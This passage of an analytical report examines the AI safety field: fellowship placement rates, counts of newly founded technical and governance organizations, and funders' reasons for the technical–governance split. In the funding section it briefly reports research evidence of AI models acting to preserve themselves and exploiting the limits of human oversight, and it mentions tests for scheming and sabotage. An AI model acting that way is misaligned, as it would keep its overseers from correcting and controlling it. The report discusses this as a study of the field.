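Between 20 and 37 of the people with offers (16% to 29%) had chosen at least one of the two governance tracks, depending on how many chose both. This range probably overstates governance's share, because many of these people had also chosen a technical track and may have ended up with a technical mentor. Only 19 people got an offer without choosing empirical research.

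MATS added governance fairly recently. After the winter 2023–24 program, MATS planned to start supporting governance mentors, and a year later governance and strategy was one of its five tracks.

Other technical programs are smaller, but there are many of them. LASR Labs takes 12 to 16 people at a time and ARENA takes 30, according to Thomas-Walters's *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (2026), an audit of 17 programs by an evaluation specialist. Only two of the 17, Horizon and the Talos Fellowship, train people solely for policy careers. The audit leaves out GovAI, so it isn't a full list, but it suggests that technical programs are more common.

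### Policy fellowships

GovAI's main program is a three-month fellowship in London or Washington, in which fellows carry out a supervised research project. GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) gives the number of fellows as 81, although the director's introduction gives 74. The higher figure is 125% more than in 2024, which implies there were about 36 fellows in 2024. GovAI expects to host around 100 in 2026.

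Applications to GovAI's fellowship rose from 9,700 in 2024 to 18,000 in 2025, when GovAI accepted about 0.45% of applicants. MATS's offer rate was almost 13 times as high.

Some of that difference may come from how the programs count. GovAI ran three cohorts in 2025, and the 18,000 applications may include people who applied more than once, whereas MATS counted each person once. But even if everyone had applied to all three GovAI cohorts, the admission rate would be about 1.4%, a quarter of MATS's. Policy fellowships are also open to people who can't program, so they presumably attract more applicants with little chance of getting in.

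GovAI supported 15 Research Scholars on one-year visiting posts in 2025 and aims for 18 to 20 in 2026. It is also trying out a fellowship track for people with experience in communications, operations, fundraising and similar work, because demand for non-research staff is growing.

After part-time training, Horizon fellows work full time in a federal agency, a congressional office or a think tank for up to two years. The 2026 cohort of 35 was the program's largest so far, according to the Horizon Institute for Public Service's *Senior Program Associate (Accelerator & Fellowship)* (2026), a job advertisement. The institute had placed more than 80 fellows since 2022, and said the main limit on further growth was its staff capacity. The advertisement doesn't include an admission rate.

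The institute also runs a part-time Career Accelerator, which offers mentoring and grants of up to $100,000 to people looking for AI policy work. The first two cohorts had more than 60 participants, and the institute wants to serve at least 100 to 150 a year.

Not all of Horizon's fellows work on AI, since the program also covers biotechnology and other new technologies. TechCongress, a similar program, placed 15 technologists in House and Senate offices in 2026, according to its *Where They're Serving*. Not all of them work on AI either, and their subjects also include data privacy and energy policy.

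### Programs that serve both sides

ERA, a ten-week fellowship in Cambridge, England, divides its places much more evenly than MATS. It plans to take 30 to 35 people in winter 2027 and pay each £10,000, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*. Each fellow will join one of three streams (technical safety, governance or technical governance), which typically have 8 to 12 fellows each. About two thirds of the places are therefore for governance, or about one third if technical governance counts as technical work. ERA doesn't give an admission rate either.

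BlueDot Impact offers free online courses and is far larger than any of the fellowships. According to its *About us* page, it trained 400 people in 2022, 900 in 2023 and 3,500 in 2024, and has trained more than 10,000 in total. If the yearly figures are complete, more than half of those people took a course in 2025 or 2026.

BlueDot Impact is the largest program in the field, but its numbers aren't comparable with those of the fellowships because each course takes only 25 to 40 hours. BlueDot says most people begin with a general course on AI strategy and then specialize in technical safety, governance or biosecurity. It doesn't say how many choose each one, so it provides no evidence on the split between technical and governance work.

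### Do technical graduates find work more easily?

AI companies hire technical safety researchers and can pay far more than governments or nonprofits. Coefficient Giving says that some of the people it tries to recruit could earn millions of dollars a year in safety jobs at big AI companies. Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026), which reproduces the call for applications, lists Horizon's base salary for its 2027 fellows as $78,000, $130,000 or at least $190,000, depending on experience.

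But the placement rates that programs report don't show a clear technical advantage:

| Program | Main focus | Reported rate | Who counts as placed |
|---|---|---|---|
| LASR Labs | Technical | 90% | Alumni who went on to work in AI safety or security |
| MATS | Technical | 80% | Alumni from before 2025 who work directly in AI safety or security |
| Horizon | Policy | Over 90% | Alumni who moved into full-time policy or government jobs |
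| GovAI | Policy | About 60% | Alumni in a longer-term AI governance job a year later |
| BlueDot Impact | Both | 25% | Graduates who found "impactful roles" within six months |

(The LASR Labs and BlueDot figures are from Thomas-Walters's audit. Talos reports 70%, or 58 of 83 alumni.)

GovAI's rate is lower than MATS's partly because GovAI uses a stricter definition. The other 40% of GovAI's alumni are mostly in graduate school, temporary jobs or other fields, and GovAI counts AI safety work outside governance as another field. If half of that 40% were doing AI safety work of any kind, GovAI's rate under MATS's definition would also be 80%.

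In one notice, MATS limits the 80% rate to people who graduated before 2025, but in another it applies the rate to alumni in general. The difference matters because many recent graduates aren't looking for jobs yet. Fellows can apply for 6 to 12 more months of funded research, and roughly 80% of applicants get it, according to MATS's *Summer 2026*.

The "over 90%" figure for Horizon in the table is about jobs after the fellowship. Horizon also matches nearly 100% of its fellows with a host organization, but it pays their salaries, so this is weak evidence that government offices have the money to hire them. The figure in the table is better evidence, although it includes jobs unrelated to AI. Horizon's fellows are also fairly employable to begin with, since most of those above the junior level have at least three years of relevant experience or a PhD.

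So the two routes seem to differ more in who pays graduates than in how likely they are to find work, and even that difference isn't absolute. GovAI's 2025 graduates went to the UK AI Security Institute and several think tanks, but also to Google DeepMind, Anthropic and the Frontier Model Forum. Many technical graduates rely on philanthropy. In a survey of MATS alumni from late 2025, about 46% of the 106 people in the published table had received funding after the program, though some of it may have been for MATS's own extension.

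We can't tell from the same survey how many technical graduates join AI companies. MATS gives the share of each cohort's respondents working at "frontier labs", and these shares average about 81%. The shares at AI safety organizations average 95%, but the accompanying text gives 50% to 80% or more. The employer columns are probably wrong or count something broader than current jobs.

ERA has no placement rate, but its *Alumni outcomes* names 27 of its more than 200 alumni and their employers. Ten are at policy think tanks, including four at GovAI, and four are at government AI institutes. None is listed at a leading AI company, although at least one has since moved to Microsoft. This fits the idea that governance graduates depend on governments and nonprofits, but ERA chose whom to list.

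### How far can one trust the placement rates?

All of these rates come from the programs themselves. Thomas-Walters found that only two of the 17 programs in the audit published a response rate for the survey behind their claims. MATS was among the more open programs, reporting a 46% response rate for an earlier survey. 123 alumni chose to answer its late-2025 survey, and MATS (2026) warns that successful alumni were overrepresented.

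Some of the rates are also hard to reconcile with the size of the field. If a quarter of the 10,000 people BlueDot has trained had found jobs in AI safety, they would number 2,500, more than twice McAleese's count of the whole field in 2025. BlueDot must be counting many jobs in other fields, such as biosecurity, or applying the 25% to a much smaller group.

The fellowships have a similar problem. Thomas-Walters cites an estimate by Weronika Żurek that 2,000 to 2,500 people will graduate from research programs in 2026. The field would have to more than double in a year for 80% of them to find new jobs in it. The estimate presumably includes many people who already work in the field or attend more than one program, but it still suggests the average placement rate is well below MATS's.

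High placement rates also don't show that a program caused the placements. None of the 17 programs has published a comparison with similar people who didn't take part. In MATS's earlier survey, 30% of alumni said they would have joined without a stipend, and people with that much motivation might well have found safety jobs anyway. Even when a program helps someone get a job, an equally good candidate might otherwise have taken it.

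Ryan Kidd of MATS replied that the program's main goal is to get talented people into the field faster, which can be valuable even if they would have arrived eventually. Kidd also quoted the founder of Apollo Research as saying that the organization wouldn't exist without MATS. A placement rate wouldn't reflect such a large effect from a single graduate.

A better test would compare fellows with applicants who nearly got in. The People Lab's *How do public service fellowship programs impact fellows' career trajectories?* does this for four US public-service fellowships outside AI, using data on more than 2,000 applicants. It found that fellows were 30 percentage points more likely than finalists to have a government job in the year after the program, and still more likely to work in government up to eight years after starting. This makes it plausible that programs like Horizon have a real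 effect too, though the size could be very different.

MATS could probably run such a comparison cheaply. In summer 2026 it put 63 people on its waiting list, half the number it offered places to. Its own analysis of three earlier cohorts found that information from applications explained only 8% to 34% of the variation in mentors' later ratings of fellows, so applicants just below the cutoff may be about as good as those just above it. Kidd argued against choosing fellows at random because a weaker cohort would be a serious loss if advanced AI is only a few years away. But MATS could follow up people on the waiting list without changing who gets in.

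Adding up the programs' figures would count some people twice. Claire Dennis, the ERA graduate now at Microsoft, was also a Research Scholar at GovAI, so both programs can count her job as a success. One technical fellow listed in ERA's *Our Summer 2026 Fellows* had already taken a BlueDot course.

The rates also don't show which side of the field graduates end up on. Another technical fellow in ERA's summer cohort is going to MIRI to work on verification protocols, which would usually count as technical governance. MATS's 80% would include an interpretability researcher who moved into policy, while GovAI's 60% would leave out a policy fellow who moved into technical safety. Measuring how many people switch would require each graduate's original track and current job, and the programs' published totals don't include both.

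## Did governance organizations multiply faster after 2023?

The number of governance organizations has grown only slightly faster than the number of technical ones since ChatGPT came out in late 2022. On the lists in McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, 20 of the 45 non-technical organizations (44%) date from 2023 or later, compared with 30 of the 69 technical ones (43%).

The common impression that only governance organizations multiplied quickly may come from Washington. *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington* (Matsakis, 2023) reported that several well-funded think tanks had opened there within months. Most had links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. New technical groups were easier to miss, since two thirds of those on McAleese's list have five full-time staff or fewer.

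### Foundings by year

The table counts the entries on both lists by the founding year that McAleese gives:

| Founded | Technical | Non-technical |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2017 | 10 | 8 |
| 2017–2019 | 3 | 9 |
| 2020 | 3 | 2 |
| 2021 | 9 | 2 |
| 2022 | 14 | 4 |
| 2023 | 10 | 7 |
| 2024 | 15 | 11 |
| 2025, to September | 5 | 2 |
| Total | 69 | 45 |

(McAleese's summary still gives 70 technical organizations, but one of those was a duplicate.)

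How much faster new groups were founded depends on the starting period. The number of new governance groups rose from 8 in 2020–2022 to 20 in 2023–2025, while the number of new technical groups rose only from 26 to 30. This comparison seems to support the common impression, but 2020–2022 was a quiet period for governance and a busy one for technical work, when Anthropic, Redwood Research and FAR.AI all started.

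A longer comparison seems fairer because it includes an earlier wave of governance groups, which began with the AI Now Institute in 2017 and ended with CSET in 2019. From 2017 to 2022, people started an average of 4.8 technical and 2.8 non-technical groups a year. From 2023 to 2025, the averages rose to 10 and 6.7, which is 2.1 times the earlier rate for technical groups and 2.4 times for governance groups.

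Both increases are probably overestimates. McAleese compiled the lists in 2025, when groups that had started years earlier and then failed were hard to find. The technical list includes only three organizations that have closed, and the non-technical list includes none.

Some of the founding dates are also debatable. McAleese dates the evaluation group METR to 2023, but it began in 2022 as ARC Evals. The list dates GovAI to 2018, while GovAI (2026) gives 2016, when it began at Yale University. Errors of a year or two matter little for the overall pattern, but they can change whether a group is counted as founded before or after ChatGPT's release.

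The 2026 dataset of AI safety grants and events records 24 foundings in 2024, the most of any year, and only 7 in 2025. This suggests a boom in 2024, but the compiler warns that recent years look busier partly because the search covered them more thoroughly.

A bigger problem is that the dataset isn't independent of McAleese's lists. The compiler found new organizations through an analysis of the field's growth on the EA Forum, where McAleese published, so the two sources agree largely because the compiler copied from the lists. McAleese's lists have 26 entries for 2024 and 7 for 2025.

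The fall in 2025 is doubtful for the same reason. McAleese's count stopped in September, and new groups take time to become visible. The dataset runs to June 2026 but lists no groups founded that year, so it has almost certainly missed some.

### What kinds of groups are new?

The next table gives examples of the organizations that McAleese dates to 2023 or later. The staff numbers are McAleese's FTE estimates.

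| Kind | Examples (year founded, FTEs) |
|---|---|
| **Governance** | |
| Government institutes | European AI Office (2024, 50), UK AI Security Institute (2023, 25 non-technical), US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (2023, 10) |
| Think tanks | SaferAI (2023, 14), CARMA (2024, 10) |
| Campaign groups | PauseAI (2023, 20), ControlAI (2023, 10) |
| Standards and professional bodies | International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (2024, 3), AI Standards Lab (2024, 2) |
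| Watchdogs | AI Whistleblower Initiative (2024, 5), AI Lab Watch (2024, 1) |
| **Technical** | |
| Evaluators | UK AI Security Institute (2023, 50 technical), METR (2023, 31), Apollo Research (2023, 19) |
| Interpretability groups | Goodfire (2024, 29), Transluce (2024, 15), Guide Labs (2024, 4) |
| Small research nonprofits | LawZero (2025, 10), Geodesic (2025, 4), Aether (2024, 3) |

The newer governance groups are less likely than the older ones to do research and more likely to do advocacy. McAleese classes 13 of the 25 non-technical organizations from before 2023 as research groups and 3 as advocacy groups. Of the 20 newer ones, 4 are research groups and 6 are advocacy groups. These numbers are small, and some of the labels are arguable. For example, the AI Futures Project counts as advocacy, although it is best known for forecasting.

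The campaign groups want the strictest rules. PauseAI organizes protests and lobbies governments to pause AI development. ControlAI combines public campaigns with detailed policy proposals. Both are larger than the typical new governance group, which has about five full-time-equivalent staff.

Other new groups do narrower jobs that hardly any separate organization did before. The AI Standards Lab turns existing research into draft text that official standards bodies can use. SaferAI, a French nonprofit, also works on standards, builds numerical models of AI risk and rates companies' safety practices. The AI Whistleblower Initiative helps employees of AI companies raise concerns safely. AI Lab Watch was essentially one person assessing what the companies do.

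The list includes very different kinds of organizations. McAleese gives the China AI Safety and Development Association, one of the new Chinese bodies, 10 FTEs. But according to *AI Safety Ecosystem Research notes* (2026), written by a contractor who tried to map the whole field for MATS, it has no staff of its own and almost no budget. It is a network of existing Chinese institutions that represents them abroad and advises the government. It may still be influential, but creating it didn't require hiring a team.

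An unusual number of the new technical groups work on interpretability. They account for seven of the 30 newer entries and include Timaeus, Simplex, Tilde and Decode Research. Most are tiny, and some are companies that can raise money from investors.

Five organizations (the UK institute, METR, Goodfire, Apollo Research and Transluce) have about 60% of the technical staff at groups dated 2023 or later. The UK institute appears on both lists, so the 50 newer entries represent 49 organizations.

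Several of the technical entries aren't really new organizations either. One is a professor's research group at George Washington University, and another is a safety team inside Meta. People starting a governance project more often have to set up a separate nonprofit, while technical researchers can do similar work inside a university or company without adding to the count. Counting organizations therefore makes governance look more active than counting teams would.

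### Groups missing from the lists

McAleese's lists leave out more governance groups than technical ones. For comparison, the online map of the field introduced in *Map of AI Safety v2* had 47 entries in March 2026 whose first category was governance or advocacy, and 57 whose first category was conceptual or empirical research.

| First category on the map | Entries | Missing from McAleese's matching list |
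|---|---|---|
| Governance or advocacy | 47 | 27 (57%) |
| Conceptual or empirical research | 57 | 21 (37%) |

The comparison is rough because the map includes a few individuals and websites, and some of its entries may have started after McAleese's count. Two of the 21 "missing" research groups appear on McAleese's non-technical list. Still, the gap is wide enough to suggest that a fuller list would add more governance groups than technical ones.

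The map doesn't give founding dates, so it is harder to tell whether a fuller list would make governance look newer. Some of the missing governance groups, such as RAND, are old, but many of the missing advocacy groups are probably recent, including Humans in Control, which the map describes as new.

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) is probably the most important omission. It lobbies Congress and does its own policy research, and was founded in 2023, according to Longterm Wiki. *AI Safety Ecosystem Research notes* lists it as having 34 employees and probably more than $20 million a year. Only two non-technical organizations on McAleese's list, GovAI and the European AI Office, are larger.

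Several smaller US advocacy groups are missing too. The AI Policy Network has lobbied Congress since early 2024. The Alliance for Secure AI Action has nine staff and launched an advertising campaign in 2025 that cost at least $100,000. The Secure AI Project works mainly at the state level, where it helped develop California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act.

McAleese's analysis also leaves out organizations outside the US. One reader was surprised not to find Pour Demain, the Australian lobbying group Good Ancestors, or the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels.

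The largest technical omission is Safe Superintelligence, which Ilya Sutskever founded after leaving OpenAI. It has raised $3 billion and has an estimated 50 employees, as many as the UK institute's technical staff. Its website has little more than a 217-word statement and a job application link, so outsiders can't tell how much of its work is safety research and how much is building more capable AI. The map lists it under capabilities first.

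A better count may be on the way. The mapping project for MATS covered the headcount and spending of every organization its contractor could find in spring 2026, and the contractor expected MATS to publish the results later in the year. The work also showed why counting organizations is hard:

- Many websites are left over from a burst of enthusiasm, with a mission statement and contact details but no sign of activity. A few of these groups may be working quietly.
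- Some people appear in senior roles at several organizations. One name came up at four, because this person had funded many safety groups and often became an adviser or leader at them.
- Some groups spend only part of their effort on AI. Non-Trivial, which supports young researchers, puts an estimated 10% to 25% of its money and effort into AI risk.

The first problem could inflate the count of either technical or governance organizations. It probably inflates the governance count more, because a campaign can start with a web page and a mailing list, while most people wouldn't count a technical group until it had published research.

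Coalitions can also make governance look bigger than it is. The Pro-Human AI Coalition, which a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute helped start, has more than 50 member organizations on four continents. But the coalition itself is only one new organization, and many of its members, which range from technology groups to philanthropies, presumably do little work on AI safety.

### Closures and changes of mission

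One of the 20 newer non-technical entries is MIRI, which is much older but changed its mission in 2024. McAleese closed its technical entry and opened a non-technical one. That is sensible for counting staff, but the new entry shouldn't count as a founding.

Two other technical entries closed in 2024: the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, which was one of the first places to study the risks of advanced AI, and an alignment group at New York University. All three closed entries date from before 2023, so the closures don't change the number of recent foundings, but they do slow the technical side's net growth. Since the end of 2022, technical entries have increased from 39 to 66 (69%) and non-technical entries from 25 to 45 (80%).

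The governance figure would be lower if McAleese's list included groups that failed. The Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group, ran out of money in 2025 after about two years. It isn't on the list, so neither its founding nor its closure counts. Its staff held more than 400 meetings with congressional staff and promoted a licensing system for advanced AI, and three congressional offices accepted its edits to draft bills.

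The 2026 dataset doesn't seem to have it either. It records 14 closures or changes of direction at 10 organizations, but only 3 are closures: the Future of Humanity Institute, OpenAI's Superalignment team and the FTX Future Fund, a grantmaker that collapsed in 2022. With so few recorded closures, nobody can work out from public data which kind of group is more likely to survive.

Changes of mission can be hard to see from outside. Ought, a nonprofit that did alignment research, turned its AI research assistant, Elicit, into a separate company in 2023 and moved most of its staff there. Ought still exists and makes grants, so a list of active organizations could include it long after its research team left.

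Other organizations add a second kind of work without giving up the first. FAR.AI, a technical research group, announced a new technical governance division in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*. The division will work with think tanks and government institutes and develop ways to check AI developers' safety claims. Because it is part of an existing technical group, it doesn't add to the count of governance organizations, though a new think tank doing the same work would.

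The next table applies these corrections to McAleese's lists one after another. The first period is twice as long as the second, so equal numbers in both periods mean the yearly rate doubled.

| Step | Technical, 2017–2022 | Technical, 2023–2025 | Non-technical, 2017–2022 | Non-technical, 2023–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As listed | 29 | 30 | 17 | 20 |
| Date METR from 2022 and GovAI from 2016 | 30 | 29 | 16 | 20 |
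| Leave out UK, US and EU government bodies | 30 | 27 | 16 | 17 |
| Treat MIRI as an old organization | 30 | 27 | 16 | 16 |
| Add ARI, the AI Policy Network and the Center for AI Policy | 30 | 27 | 16 | 19 |

After all the corrections, the yearly rate of foundings rose 1.8-fold for technical groups and 2.4-fold for governance groups. The last correction favors governance because it adds only groups with known recent dates and no missing technical groups. Without it, the governance increase is 2.0-fold. Governance foundings therefore probably sped up more, but both increases were large.

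Only three of the 20 newer governance entries are UK, US or EU government bodies, so most of the new organizations are private even though governments did much of the hiring.

### The large organizations of 2026

The number of new organizations became even less informative in 2026, when a few very large ones appeared. The clearest example is Resolution, which started in June and announced its $160 million grant in July, as Pirate Wires' *Resolution lands $160M commitment* (2026) reported.

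Resolution adds at most one to the number of technical organizations, and arguably none. Its founders came from two groups already on McAleese's list, the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team and Timaeus. Timaeus merged into Resolution, which then took in a team that works on agent foundations, the mathematical theory of how idealized agents reason and act. That team joined partly to try using AI to speed up its research, according to *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team*.

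So the number of technical organizations could stay flat or fall while technical research expands. The number could also rise while research stays flat, since some of Resolution's first researchers would have been doing alignment research anyway. How much research Resolution adds depends on how many more people it hires and how much computing it buys.

The 17 newer governance groups that McAleese lists outside the UK, US and EU governments have a total of 110 FTEs. If each FTE costs $200,000 a year, which is only an assumption, these groups together spend roughly $22 million a year. The unconditional $108 million of Resolution's grant, spread over three years, would be $36 million a year, more than all 17 groups combined.

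McAleese's list also leaves out a lot of governance spending. ARI's estimated budget of more than $20 million a year is nearly as large as the total for those 17 groups. Public First Action, which launched after McAleese's count, has raised about $100 million. Governance therefore has at least one new organization on a scale similar to Resolution's, although it spends its money on political advocacy instead of research.

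Public First Action is also expanding through projects that a list of organizations would not show. In July 2026 it launched a $15 million effort to build support for AI safeguards among Republicans and conservatives, according to *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project* (Baeza Garcia, 2026). That would pay for a think tank of about 25 people for three years at the same assumed cost.

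Newer election groups are harder to classify. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026), a guide to AI politics, places two super PACs, Tomorrow Together and Guardrails Alliance, in an "AI populist" faction. It treats this faction as separate from AI safety, even though both oppose the industry's preferred candidates. Such groups may also shut down or become inactive between elections, so counting them in 2026 could make governance appear to shrink in 2027.

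Established governance organizations are growing too. GovAI has opened a permanent office in Washington and hopes to expand its US policy research team from five people to dozens over the coming years. A team of 30 would be larger than all but two of the non-technical entries on McAleese's list, one of which is GovAI.

Like Jacob Tsimerman's institute, the Institute for Responsible Superintelligence (RESI) is new and technical. It draws on researchers from cryptography and other fields. It aims to define safety precisely and design systems whose properties people can analyze before using them, as cryptographers do with secure communication. It also expects that it will need to influence policy and regulation to succeed, so it may not stay purely technical.

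In September 2026, Coefficient Giving launched Project Tailwind to find and fund people who could start ambitious AI safety projects. It thinks many of them work at leading AI companies. Founders from those companies seem more likely to start technical groups than governance groups, since most of the companies' safety staff are technical. If so, new technical groups could outnumber new governance groups again in 2027, as they did in 2021 and 2022.

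## What reasons do funders give for the split?

None of the large funders seems to have published a target for dividing its money between technical and governance work. They sometimes explain why they are putting more into one, and Coefficient Giving has explained the most. Its reasons have changed several times since 2020, mainly because AI systems improved and governments lost some of their interest in regulating them. How much it gave to each kind of work also depended heavily on which of its teams had staff to find and investigate grants.

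### Doubts about regulation

Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, began a 2020 explanation of its AI governance grants with an example from 1991, when the Carnegie and MacArthur foundations paid for a task force on nuclear weapons in the collapsing Soviet Union. The task force's report helped Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar build support for a program that had eliminated more than 7,600 warheads by 2013. Open Philanthropy hoped to fund AI work with a similarly large effect on policy, but accepted that it might never succeed.

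Open Philanthropy had difficulty knowing which policies to support. Tighter regulation in the US and Europe might reduce catastrophic risks, or it might increase them by giving an advantage to countries with lower safety standards. Open Philanthropy called this "sign uncertainty", meaning it couldn't tell whether achieving a goal would do good or harm.

Its worked example compares two $1 million grants that are equally likely to succeed:

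| | Chance of 100 units of benefit | Chance of no effect | Chance of 100 units of harm | Expected benefit | Cost per unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grant that can only fail | 40% | 60% | 0% | 40 units | $25,000 |
| Grant that could also do harm | 40% | 40% | 20% | 20 units | $50,000 |

A modest chance of harm makes the second grant half as good. If that chance were 40%, the expected benefit would be zero.

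Open Philanthropy had met this problem more often in governance than in technical alignment grants. This may be the clearest reason any funder has given for preferring technical work, although Open Philanthropy used it mainly to choose among governance projects. It favored four kinds:

- research on how AI might develop and which policy goals would help
- research and advocacy for the few goals it already trusted, such as better methods for making sure that advanced AI systems work as intended
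- scholarships, career advice and other ways to bring capable people into the field
- training and advice for governments and companies

The grants fit this reasoning fairly well. Open Philanthropy listed 37 grants from 2015 to 2020 that it made at least partly for their effect on AI governance, and estimated that 22 were more than 90% for governance. Most of those 22 went to universities, think tanks and individual researchers, and none clearly went to a group campaigning for tighter AI rules.

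Funders' uncertainty about whether governance work will help or harm explains which kinds they fund better than it explains how much they spend. Open Philanthropy committed $55 million to CSET in 2019 despite this uncertainty, since a think tank can advise governments without first deciding whether regulation is good.

The list also shows that Open Philanthropy wasn't managing a strict split at the time. It estimated that 35% to 90% of its 2017 grant to OpenAI, or $10.5 million to $27 million, supported governance, though the 2026 dataset counts the grant as technical. Open Philanthropy called these percentages guesses and said they had no official role in its budgeting.

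### Why technical giving rose in 2025

By 2025 Open Philanthropy was more willing to support particular policies. Berger and Oehlsen wrote that governments had policy tools they "can and should use right now" against catastrophic risks. Their examples of valuable work included California's SB 53 and the Preserving American Dominance in AI Act, a bipartisan proposal in Congress. They noted that Open Philanthropy hadn't funded everything they listed. They were still skeptical of rules that would do little about the worst risks.

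Governments had become less interested in AI safety. In March 2025, Berger described policy progress in 2024 as disappointing. California's governor vetoed a bill that would have protected whistleblowers at AI companies and required risk assessments. A much-discussed series of forums in the US Senate didn't lead to significant legislation. France renamed the next AI safety summit the AI Action Summit and gave safety a smaller role. An organized lobby against safety regulation also appeared. Berger hadn't expected so much opposition and wondered whether safety advocates had provoked some of it by overreaching.

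Technical research had meanwhile become more productive. Researchers could now look for long-predicted problems in real systems, and had found suggestive evidence of models acting to preserve themselves or exploiting the limits of human oversight. Berger expected research to become still more productive, because more capable models would let researchers test more predictions and try countermeasures.

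Berger also thought that Open Philanthropy should have expanded its technical grants sooner. Berger attributed the delay mainly to difficulty hiring qualified senior people and disappointing results from earlier technical grants, but didn't say which mattered more.

Later events support Berger's account of technical work. Open Philanthropy built up its technical team, opened a call for proposals, and more than tripled its technical giving in a year. A year later, Coefficient Giving explained that better models had made experimental safety research more tractable, and that the main limits were now money and talent rather than a lack of promising approaches. Berger had made much the same argument before most of the money went out, so the explanation wasn't invented afterward.

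However, there is no sign that weaker prospects for legislation reduced governance funding. The governance team gave over $140 million in 2025. In early 2026, Coefficient Giving wrote that it expected to "continue growing" its governance giving, which suggests the amount had already been rising.

This isn't necessarily inconsistent. When opponents are well organized, another dollar for policy work could do less good because laws are harder to pass, or more good because those opponents would otherwise go unanswered. Think tanks also take years to build, and a funder that waits until governments are interested may find that nobody has prepared a usable proposal. Berger didn't discuss these possibilities publicly, so the fall in policy appetite is better evidence of why technical work looked attractive than of how much funding governance should receive.

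### Why the grants got bigger in 2026

In March 2026, Coefficient Giving described its approach to AI as diversified and said it had no single theory of how to make AI go well. It preferred work that seemed useful in many possible futures.

Historically, it had tried to equalize marginal returns, meaning the good done by the next dollar in each area. If another $1 million would do more good in technical research than in governance, the funder should move money to technical research until the next dollar would do equal good in both. Under this rule, the split results from many separate decisions, and nobody has to choose it directly. A 50–50 split would not show which side matters more overall.

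But Coefficient Giving was moving away from focusing closely on how to spend the next dollar. Some of its best grants had gone to organizations that didn't exist until its staff recruited a founder or helped set them up. It would never have made those grants by comparing proposals it had already received. It wanted more staff to take responsibility for an entire problem, while staying open to grantees' own ideas.

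In September 2026, Coefficient Giving gave two reasons for making larger grants more quickly:

- AI that transforms society might arrive within a few years. The leader of its catastrophic-risk work had moved toward this view because of faster progress, AI agents that write code, and the rapid growth of AI companies' revenue.
- A wave of new donations might be coming. Organizations need time to hire and plan, so money they receive now is worth more than the same money in two years, and it also prepares them to use later donations well.

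Neither reason obviously favors technical or governance work. Passing a law and doing basic research can both take years, and both kinds of organization need time to grow.

The way Coefficient Giving acted on these reasons probably favored technical work. It encouraged its strongest grantees to ask for more computing power and for higher salaries to compete for top talent, and technical groups can generally use more of both than policy groups. A general decision to spend faster can therefore raise technical research's share of funding even if nobody has decided that technical work is more important.

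Some other donors find short timelines a less helpful guide. When someone asked in 2025 about a plan for giving away money before advanced AI arrives, Jaan Tallinn, who finances the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), replied in *jaan tallinn's 2024 philanthropy overview* that there was no plan. Tallinn added that even if money were certain to stop mattering in two years, it wouldn't be obvious what to spend it on. Coefficient Giving had a team working on that question by 2026, but it hasn't published a list of what it would buy.

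### Visibility, safeguards and capacity

Each of the three parts of the strategy that Berger and Oehlsen describe includes both technical and governance work. The table sorts their main examples into the usual categories:

| Part of the strategy | Technical examples | Governance and other examples |
|---|---|---|
| Visibility: knowing what AI systems can do and where they are heading | Tests for scheming, sabotage and dangerous capabilities; research on how well one can predict a model's performance | Threat modeling, forecasts, journalism, analysis of how much access auditors need |
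| Safeguards: preventing the worst outcomes | Interpretability, control, defenses against misuse, information security | If-then company policies, safety standards, legislation, international coordination |
| Capacity: having people and institutions that can respond | Workshops for new research fields, technical fellowships | Policy fellowships, support for people entering government |

Berger and Oehlsen don't label the examples this way, and several could fit in another category. Capacity is especially hard to sort because many of the fellowships and career programs they describe prepare people to work in nonprofits, government and companies.

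The scheme gives a reason to fund both kinds of work together. Evaluations can identify a risk, but somebody still has to reduce it, either with a technical safeguard or with a rule that makes developers use one. A law that requires testing is of little use without good tests. If the two kinds of work depend on each other like this, comparing their average value may not be very helpful, because the value of more governance work depends on how much technical work already exists.

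The three parts shouldn't necessarily get equal amounts. Berger and Oehlsen give no weights for them, and the parts don't match the funder's teams. For example, its technical and governance teams both pay for evaluations. The scheme is therefore useful for deciding whether a project belongs in the portfolio, but it can't explain why technical or governance work received a particular share.

Open Philanthropy also wants to support experts who disagree with it and with one another. It cites two groups it had funded whose papers pointed in opposite directions on whether AI models made biological attacks easier. A funder with this principle will support a broad mix of work even when its leaders favor one approach.

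### Closing a governance call while expecting to give more

Coefficient Giving closed its open call for governance proposals on January 25, 2026, because it wanted staff to spend more time looking for important gaps and getting someone to fill them. It still expected its governance giving to grow that year.

The call had worked well for certain kinds of projects. First grants were typically $200,000 to $2 million a year for one or two years. Coefficient Giving generally preferred researchers attached to established institutions and discouraged proposals for new organizations with several broad aims. Reaching the governance team's total for 2025 would take about 85 first grants in the middle of that range, and each would need investigating.

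Few of the applications addressed the gaps that Coefficient Giving cared about most. In a spring 2026 appeal for job applicants, its AI teams said that dozens of new projects needed to start, including a credible scorecard for AI companies, technology for verifying agreements, and more independent auditors. They said they would also have preferred to keep the call open, but didn't have enough people.

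Starting organizations takes much more staff time per dollar at first, so governance grants could grow slowly for a year or two before rising quickly. Total governance spending in 2026 would therefore be a poor test of whether the change worked.

The other large change was Caleb Watney's appointment in July 2026 to oversee US AI policy. According to Coefficient Giving, Luke Muehlhauser helped recruit Watney to take over that work from him, and Watney started hiring a team of grantmakers and people with policy experience.

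Watney's reasons for funding policy work sound a lot like those from 2020. Watney thinks philanthropy should build capable institutions and have carefully checked ideas and thoughtful people ready when officials need them. This doesn't require certainty about which regulations would help. The main difference is scale, since the US policy work now has a managing director and will have its own team.

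### Why other funders choose differently

#### Jaan Tallinn

Tallinn has given the most specific list of policies, which includes data center certification, speed limits on AI development, laws that make developers liable for harm, labels for AI products, committees that could veto dangerous projects, and ways to switch systems off. Tallinn also wants to support more constructive work, such as safety specifications, hardware-level controls, and AI that helps people think better. Tallinn has since said the list badly needs an update.

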